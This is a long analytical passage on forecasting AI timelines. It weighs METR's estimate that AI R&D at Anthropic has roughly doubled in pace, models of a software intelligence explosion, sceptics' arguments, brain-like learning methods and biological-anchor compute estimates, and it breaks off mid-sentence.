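The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
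| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is too narrow to serve as a range for the true speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the tasks' relative difficulty produce the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

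METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Other companies may also tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a worse guide to real ability. The 1.4 figure still deserves serious weight in estimates of the whole field's speed, rather than one company's.

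Including Anthropic's unreleased models strengthens the evidence for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by a return to Anthropic's old pace. The public models alone leave that possibility open. METR dated the models from when most Anthropic employees could use them, so late public releases don't distort the trend.

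METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these factors. Another said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

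Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR's guess of 80% depends more on this hidden evidence than the benchmark trend does, so it deserves less weight from outsiders.

Anthropic's own statements give some reason to trust METR's account. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet twofold. METR saw the private version of the same report and calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of its indicators. METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

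METR also looked for anything that might stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. For a fast scenario, an estimator can reasonably assume that the present pace lasts through 2027. The finding covers one company for one year, so it gives much less support to an assumption about 2030.

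### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiments need chips too. In late November Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that experiment compute probably deserves much of the credit that METR gave to AI. He used a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

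*L* is research labour, whether by people or AI, and *C* is experiment compute. If AI doubles *L* while *C* stays the same, software progress becomes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. But researchers then have twice as many ideas to test, so extra chips are worth more to the company. In this formula, the value of an extra chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If the price of chips hasn't changed, a company that had the right balance before will therefore double *C* too, which adds a factor of 2^0.45 = 1.37. Together, the two doublings make progress 1.46 × 1.37 = 2 times as fast.

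Because the factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives labour 55% and compute 45%. The split is the same for any increase, as long as the company scales labour and compute by the same factor. Tadepalli applies it to the 80% that METR attributed to AI. AI's share becomes 0.55 × 80% = 44%, compute gets 0.45 × 80% = 36%, and the remaining 20% stays with other causes.

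The argument depends on how a company would respond. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, lists the conditions under which the argument fails. One is that chips get more expensive as the company uses more of them, for example because it must take them from paying customers. For AI to account for 80% of the joint gain, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. If costs rose that fast, a tenfold increase in labour would justify only about twice as much compute.

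Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips into research. If it made only 30% of the ideal adjustment, measured in logarithms, AI's share of the joint gain would be 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.3), or 80%. Tadepalli doubts this, because dividing up compute is one of the main decisions at any leading AI company. Labour might also matter more than the formula assumes. With exponents of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, AI would get 72% of the total acceleration. But companies appear to spend less on research staff than on research compute, which would be odd if labour mattered nine times as much.

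The argument shows what Anthropic had reason to do, but METR did not verify how the company actually divided its compute. METR and Tadepalli may also disagree less than their percentages suggest. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had produced more ideas to test, METR could fairly count the whole gain as an effect of AI.

The distinction still matters for a forecast because the next time AI doubles research labour, the speed-up would be twofold if experiment compute also doubled, but only 1.46-fold if it did not.

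### Why uplift is larger than the speed-up

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People find it hard to judge their own *uplift*, the factor by which AI tools raise the output of research staff. In an early-2025 trial by METR, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

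In a repeat of that trial with newer tools, METR (2026) found that many developers would no longer take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain the most are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to underestimate the benefit. Estimates also depend on the wording of the question. In a less rigorous survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work.

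Even an accurate uplift figure would be larger than the resulting speed-up in AI progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, illustrates this with a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. A standard economic model then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Software progress speeds up by less than that, because experiments still need compute.

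The factor shrinks further when converted from software progress to overall progress. Cotra (2026) stresses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that overall progress comes from both software and growing training compute. The last row of the table assumes that each used to contribute half of overall progress and that only software has sped up.

| Quantity | Increase | Calculation |
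|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8-fold | Anthropic's count |
| Researcher uplift | 2.83-fold | 8^0.5 |
| Software progress | 1.77-fold | 2.83^0.55, with the same experiment compute |
| Overall progress | 1.39-fold | (1.77 + 1) / 2 |

The uplift of 2.83 hardly changes with how well code can substitute for other research work. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will spend less time coding and more time thinking. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made them about 23 times faster at coding, and the uplift is 2.75. If code can replace most other work, they will code nearly all day, and the uplift is 3.07.

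The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. Kwa roughly estimates 1.83 times as many, which would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the uplift falls to about 2. Researchers may also be writing programs of little value that they wouldn't have written before. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

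Cotra works in the opposite direction, from the doubling of overall progress to uplift. If software used to contribute half of overall progress, it must now improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. She allows for software improving two to three times as fast. She also treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. The uplift must then be between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she suggests the uplift may have reached about 10 by now.

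That is close to the 12 from the staff polls, but far above Kwa's 2.5. Some of the gap may be real improvement between spring and October, and some may arise because Kwa deliberately leaves out any help with work other than coding. Compute could explain much of the rest. Cotra assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. If Anthropic instead increased it in step with labour, as Tadepalli expects, software could improve three times as fast with an uplift of only three. Outsiders would need to know how much compute Anthropic's experiments used to choose between these accounts.

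### Choosing a starting speed

Anthropic has begun to publish another kind of evidence. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI R&D is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. AI's share of the work does not measure speed-up either. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would take three quarters as long, a speed-up of only 1.33 times. The share is more useful for judging how close a company is to full automation, and some forecasters already extrapolate it for that purpose.

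For a fast scenario, an estimator could start with twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, then repeat the calculation at 1.3 and 3 times that pace to see how far the estimated date moves. These speeds apply to well-specified tasks. Research judgement needs a separate, more cautious figure because no one has measured a comparable trend for it.

The estimator must also avoid counting AI's help twice, because the present pace already includes whatever AI contributes to research. If a model predicts that full automation would make progress ten times as fast as it was without AI, and AI has already doubled the pace, only a fivefold speed-up remains.

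## Estimating how much automated research could speed up progress

If AI could do research without people, progress might keep getting faster. That depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Each improvement provides more or better automated researchers, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has AI that can do all of its research, and the AI finds an algorithm that gives the same results with half the compute. The company can now run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, or use the saving to train a more capable model. With more research labour, it may find the next improvement sooner, and that improvement adds still more labour. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call this process a software intelligence explosion if it makes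 AI dramatically more capable on existing hardware.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large the automated workforce could be at the start. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per researcher gives 20 million automated researchers. This figure would fall to 2 million if a day's work took ten times as many tokens, or rise to 200 million if it took a tenth as many.

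Even the low figure is hundreds of times the few thousand researchers that leading companies employ. But it assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI will stop serving customers. If research got a tenth of the chips, the central estimate would fall to 2 million. The number of agents is also a poor guide to the quality of their research. Millions of agents with the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues observed would mostly produce more papers that reviewers reject.

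### The growth model

Chan and colleagues describe the race between added labour and harder ideas with one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- *A* is software quality, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed set of chips, and *dA/dt* is the rate at which it improves over time *t*.
- *E* is effective research labour, whether people or AI supply it.
- *λ* (lambda) sets how much more progress extra labour brings at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice the labour makes progress twice as fast.
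- *β* (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If labour stays the same, every doubling of *A* divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β. With β at 1, the growth rate halves.

Under full automation, Chan and colleagues assume that *E* is proportional to *A*, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. This is easy to justify when software makes AI cheaper to run, since a company can run twice as many AI researchers each time *A* doubles. The assumption is harder to justify when software makes the AI more capable, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth.

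Putting *kA* in place of *E* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Progress therefore accelerates only if the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

For their example, Chan and colleagues average the results for three fields of AI in Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. Later doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and so on.

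Progress becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39 = 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The result is very sensitive to r. Only λ varies in the table, while β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months. The values 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest central estimates for the three fields.

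| r | Each doubling takes | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 53% as long as the last | 9 months | 13-fold |
| 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.2 | 87% as long | 31 months | 90,000-fold |
| 1 | Equally long | Never | – |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | Never; the pace halves after 30 months | – |

The last column matters because software cannot improve for ever on the same chips. Nobody knows where the limit is, but a 90,000-fold improvement is much more likely to exceed it than a 13-fold one. An r slightly above 1 might therefore never produce a tenfold speed-up.

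An r below 1 would still allow a lot of progress. Over the 17 months of the example, software would improve about 14-fold with r at 1 and about ninefold with r at 0.8. If human-level AI requires only a ninefold improvement, an r of 0.8 would be enough to reach it in about that time, even though the feedback loop would be weakening.

### How far to trust the 17 months

The example starts from today's pace of software progress, although a company that had just automated its research would probably already be progressing faster. If automation tripled the pace on the first day, progress would reach ten times today's pace after 4.4 months instead of 17 months.

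The equation gives absurd answers for sudden changes in the size of the workforce, so it is a poor way to calculate that first jump. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million multiplies labour by 10,000. With λ at 1.40, progress becomes 400,000 times as fast, and the first doubling takes about 30 seconds. No useful experiment finishes in that time. Ho and Whitfill warn about this problem, because economists developed the equation for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year, and the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel.

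The λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. Doubling the number of researchers would immediately make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would surely duplicate each other's work. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up then takes 32 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but estimating how soon also requires λ − β.

If the loop in the example kept running, software quality would become infinite after 19 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example, software would be doubling about every two weeks by the ninth doubling, much less time than a large training run takes today. Growth could also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and Ord thinks researchers have neglected this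 possibility.

The early doublings are more believable. The first four take about 12.5 months in total, and each takes at least two months. By the end of them, progress is three times as fast as at the start. For a fast scenario, a threefold speed-up about a year after full automation is easier to defend than a tenfold one after 17 months, though both require r to be about 1.4.

### Where the values of r come from

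Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. If research effort doubles and software becomes four times as good, r is 2. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and compared its growth with existing estimates of how quickly the field's algorithms had improved.

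The 90% interval for r is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data in those fields fit either a fading or an accelerating loop. Eth and Davidson had earlier concluded that r was probably above 1, but they too measured effort by the number of researchers in a field, so their result adds only a little evidence.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of the best algorithms threefold. In natural logarithms, these rates are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Compute accounted for roughly two thirds of research spending, which gives

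r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

A reasonable change in method thus moves the estimate from clearly above 1 to slightly below it.

All these figures describe research in which compute grew along with staff. In a software intelligence explosion, labour grows while the supply of chips stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour contributes only a third of research effort, every estimate of r should fall by a factor of three. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would then become 0.4 to 0.6, and the feedback loop would fade. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also treats experiment compute as a separate input that stays constant. The 17-month example leaves out this constraint, so anyone who uses it is assuming that automated researchers find ways around a shortage of experiments.

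Chan and colleagues list other reasons why the true r could differ from the estimates. It could be lower because the estimates come from a period when developers were rapidly increasing their compute. Some gains that researchers credited to algorithms may have come from the extra compute, or from algorithms that help only at large scale.

The value of r could be higher because most estimates leave out post-training enhancements such as better tool use. Better AI may also be worth more than the model assumes, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill add that language models build on ideas from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. Including academia would lower the estimated growth in research effort and so raise r.

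Other problems could make the estimate too high or too low. The number of papers depends on where a researcher draws the boundary of a field. The estimates also measure the efficiency of training models, while the number of automated researchers depends more directly on the efficiency of running them. Research on running models more efficiently might have quite different returns.

On this evidence, an r above 1 with fixed compute is possible but not the central estimate. A minimum-time estimate can use this assumption if the stated conditions include it.

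### The case that the loop is too weak

Many sceptics, including Lambert (2026) in *Lossy self-improvement*, accept that AI helps to improve AI but deny that the process will run away. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Naam measures the loop with a model from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It applies while people still do part of the research, so it can test the loop as it is now. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

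loop strength = (returns to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software efficiency)

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last number at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen with training compute. This means that a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of efficiency adds 6.5 points, so a 15% gain in efficiency adds about 1 point (6.5 × 0.15).

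Suppose that one more ECI point for a model raises research effort by 15%. With returns of 1, software eventually becomes 15% more efficient, which adds another point, and the process repeats without more staff or chips. If a point raises research effort by less than 15%, each round is smaller than the one before.

To estimate how much each point adds to engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold increase in productivity. Over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. The loop strength is then 0.56, so the loop would have to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

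Naam's gap is much larger, but modest changes to the inputs produce it. The fourfold uplift is probably too high. It also applies only to people's work, while research effort includes compute as well. The table shows the effect of lower uplifts and of the formula Tadepalli used, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55.

| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | Labour's exponent | Loop strength | How many times stronger the loop must be |
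|---|---|---|---|
| 4, from Anthropic's staff | 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 4, from Anthropic's staff | 0.55 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 2.5, Kwa's central estimate | 0.55 | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| 2, upper figure for value of work in METR's survey | 0.55 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| 1.4, lower figure in the same survey | 0.55 | 0.08 | 13 |

In this version of the calculation, a gap of 5 to 10 times corresponds to an uplift of about 1.6 to 2.4. That was a fair reading of the evidence for the first half of 2026.

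Smith (2026) summarises Naam's other arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* One is that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Another is that, as easy ideas run out, each gain in ability should produce a smaller speed-up, and keeping up the pace will take exponentially more compute and money. Naam also argues that large groups of agents work less well than many people believe, which would put the effective workforce below 20 million.

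The evidence on short tasks probably matters most for a minimum-time estimate. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 89 to 131 days, a 33-fold gap means real research lags the benchmark trend by 15 to 22 months. Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI had widened since June, which would mean the delay is growing.

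### What METR's findings change

In September, Naam also argued that there was no sign of AI progress accelerating. But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes his claim hard to maintain for at least that company. According to Smith, the sceptics Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last.

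A doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips. A loop that is too weak for that still amplifies whatever a company adds from outside. With a loop strength of 0.5, one ECI point from new chips leads to another half point, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. Once the pace has settled, progress is faster by this factor:

1 / (1 − loop strength)

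Naam's gap of 5 to 10 times implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the doubling, which implies a 1.8-fold speed-up from AI alone and a loop strength of 0.44. Using Tadepalli's lower share for AI, 44%, reduces the loop strength to 0.31. Using the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found across all developers, with AI still causing 80% of it, gives a loop strength of 0.24. Under these last three estimates, the loop would have to be roughly two to four times as strong to sustain itself.

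This calculation is rough because it assumes that AI contributed almost nothing before the acceleration and that the pace has finished adjusting to AI's help. If the pace is still rising, the loop is stronger than these figures suggest. METR's 80% also depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that the company was due to sell shares to the public in the same month, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Even without METR's figure, the benchmark scores make a loop strength of 0.1 look too low.

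The loop has probably been getting stronger. Early ECI points brought almost no uplift, so an average over 16 points understates the uplift from the latest ones. If the whole fourfold uplift came with the last eight points, the loop strength in the table's second row would double to 0.62. The returns to research are also uncertain. If returns are 1.39, as in the 17-month example, a point has to add only 11% to research effort for the loop to sustain itself. But returns could also be below 1, because research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

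Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that their result refutes a software intelligence explosion. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Based on the same work, Chan and colleagues write that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

Smith also describes a reply to the sceptics from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects the threshold to come suddenly. Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition in 2023 to solving famous problems in 2026. In his view, both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, and both produce results that a machine can check. The comparison fits checkable work, such as speeding up a training program, better than it fits research judgement.

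Whether the loop's strength exceeds 1 matters less for a minimum-time estimate than the debate suggests. A loop with a strength of 0.8 is too weak to run by itself, but it would eventually make progress five times as fast for as long as the company kept adding chips and staff at the old rate. So even if Naam is right that no runaway is coming, human-level AI could still arrive years ahead of the old trend.

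### Growth spurts and narrow progress

A loop that passes 1 may later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, which would produce growth spurts. Suppose training has two necessary stages, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original, a gain of 1.8 times. Making it a million times as efficient cuts the total only to about 50%. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that.

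AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that help AI improve AI narrow capabilities, and those that matter to the wider economy broad capabilities. They think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, and that it would occur mostly in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics.

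The effect on the estimated date depends on how the estimator defines human-level AI. A narrow acceleration could bring an Automated Coder much closer but leave TED-AI, which has to beat experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, years away. A narrow acceleration could also lead to broader progress. For example, an AI that only optimises benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would quickly speed up progress on other tasks.

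### A brain-like learning method

People could also find such a method before AI has automated research. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, describes this route in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). For the sake of argument, and without fully believing it, he assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks, that people could understand this algorithm, and that someone will eventually work it out.

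The compute estimate starts from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra. If simulating a brain takes 10^15 operations a second, then simulating the roughly 10^9 seconds from birth to the age of 30 takes

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

At 2019 prices, this would cost about $10 million. Cotra multiplied the figure by about 1,000, partly because neural networks need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She gave this method only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She also thought that if human-level AI were so cheap, some company would probably have built it already.

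Byrnes replies that no company can use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He adds that a brain-like algorithm should need about as little data as a brain. He expects it to need less than 10^24 FLOP, because programmers would write the algorithm directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. For example, a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm might become one line of code with a sine function.

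Engineers would then have to turn the discovery into a working system. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made it popular in 2012, to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses three to six years for a brain-like method, since chips, money and trained staff are already in place. Training the game-playing system AlphaStar took 10^23 FLOP over 14 days, so ten times as much would take 140 days if the new method could be spread over chips equally well. He gives at least a 25% chance that widely used, industrial-scale systems would exist within ten years of the discovery, and that training one would cost under $10 million.

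Those engineering times date from before AI wrote most of the leading companies' code. If AI made the engineering ten times as fast, it would take four to seven months instead of three to six years. Adding 140 days of training gives about eight to twelve months from discovery to human-level AI. A shortage of chips would hardly slow this route, because leading companies already have far more compute than it needs.

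The discovery itself has no such schedule. Researchers could find the algorithm next month or never, and automated researchers might find it sooner than people would, so an estimator can only guess a yearly probability. A yearly probability of 1% gives about a 5% chance of discovery within five years, and 5% gives about 23%. A 23% chance is enough to bring forward the early percentiles of a forecast even if research on present methods stalled completely.

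## Checking whether computing power would hold progress back

A brain-like learning method might need few chips, but every other fast route builds on present methods, which need a great many. The estimate therefore depends on whether anyone will have enough compute to train human-level AI, whether automated researchers would have enough left for experiments, and how quickly the supply of chips can grow.

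### How much compute training might take

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the classic attempt to estimate limits on the compute that training requires. Cotra asked how much compute it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and used the computation that went into producing a brain as a guide.

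Her lowest estimate, which Byrnes started from, is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in its first 30 years. She called the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary, but pointed out that GPT-3 had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and that AlphaStar had needed 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies also start with evolved abilities, such as an intuitive grasp of faces, that an AI might need extra compute to learn.

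The highest estimate covers the nervous systems of all animals since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumed that the average animal was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons perform some 10^4 FLOP a second, and that 10^21 animals were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

She thought there was about a 10% chance that even this would be too little. But it is probably far more than necessary, because natural selection wastes a lot of computation. Populations are larger than a search for intelligence would need, and whether an animal survives depends heavily on luck.

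Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which ask what it would take to train a neural network that uses about ten times as much computation as a brain. Astral Codex Ten (2022) reduces the calculation to

training compute ≈ 10^30 × *H* FLOP

where *H* is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience it takes to find out whether an action worked. (This is not the same as METR's time horizon.) Someone playing a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone starting a company may have to wait ten years. Cotra did not know which is closer to what human-level AI has to learn, so she used three ranges for *H*, from one second up to about 32 years.

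Her remaining estimate also assumes a horizon of years, but with a model that has only 750 million adjustable numbers, one for each byte of information in the human genome. This lowers the requirement to about 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model.

### Why passing the lowest estimate settled little

According to Epoch AI, training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the computation in a human childhood and youth. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026). The largest training runs of 2026 have therefore also reached Cotra's raised estimate, but they are about 14 orders of magnitude below the estimate for evolution.

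These models still lack several of the abilities that most definitions of human-level AI require. The lifetime estimate gives enough compute only if the algorithm learns about as efficiently as a child, and nobody has such an algorithm. But these gaps don't show that human-level AI is impossible or that it needs much more compute. Even if the lifetime estimate was the right guide, Cotra thought there was a 50% chance that training would take more than 10^27 FLOP.

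The lifetime figure is not a hard lower bound either. Estimates of the brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, which implies 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime. An algorithm better than the brain's could need even less.

The evolution figure isn't a hard upper bound either. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that natural selection acts on whole organisms and their surroundings, so a true bound would have to cover every atom involved, not just the neurons. It puts the total at 10^70 FLOP. Its own inputs multiply to at most 10^60, but nobody could run a computation of either size.

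In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. Epoch AI describes training one huge model as a "soft upper bound", because it is an unusually brute-force way to build AI. An upper bound is less useful than a lower bound for estimating the minimum time. It suggests when a lack of compute would stop being a good reason to expect delay, but someone could find a method that needs less compute long before then.

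### What the anchors imply now

Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the forecast's error to one input. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, based mainly on a study of image recognition, but they became three times as efficient each year. Together with somewhat faster growth in compute, this made effective training compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a difference of about 700-fold over six years. Tom Davidson's updated version of her model gave a median of 2043, which moves to 2030 with the corrected growth rates. An error in one trend can therefore move a median by more than a decade and make a 10th percentile much too late.

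We can use the same correction to project when the largest training runs might reach each estimate. Algorithms have become roughly 3^6, or 729, times more efficient since 2020, so a run of 10^27 FLOP today is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in Cotra's terms. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues and efficiency still triples each year, the largest runs will grow about 15-fold a year in Cotra's terms.

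| Estimate | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | When the largest run reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^27 | 5% | About 2024 |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% | 2028 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2029 |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2030 |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% | After 2030 |
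| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | After 2030 |

If the method behind one of these medians is right, reaching that median gives only an even chance of having enough compute. The dates also assume a training run of 6 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, over 600 times the size of today's. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth in compute to longer training runs. If runs stop getting longer after 2027, the 2030 date moves several months later.

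The weights are out of date too. In 2020 Cotra moved probability away from amounts of compute that companies could already afford, because nobody had built transformative AI with them. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, and would remove more than half of it today. Each larger training run that fails to produce transformative AI is a reason to shift more weight towards the higher estimates.

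Even so, a shortage of training compute does not rule out human-level AI around 2028 to 2030. Anyone proposing an earlier date has to assume that training needs less compute than most of these estimates suggest.

### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce experiments

A company with enough compute for one enormous training run may still have too little for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that OpenAI's chips could run 20 million automated researchers. If half the chips ran 10 million researchers and the other half ran experiments, about 11 researchers would share each experiment chip. If 3,000 human researchers used those experiment chips instead, each would have about 290.

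Whether this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If labour and compute have equal weight, a common formula is

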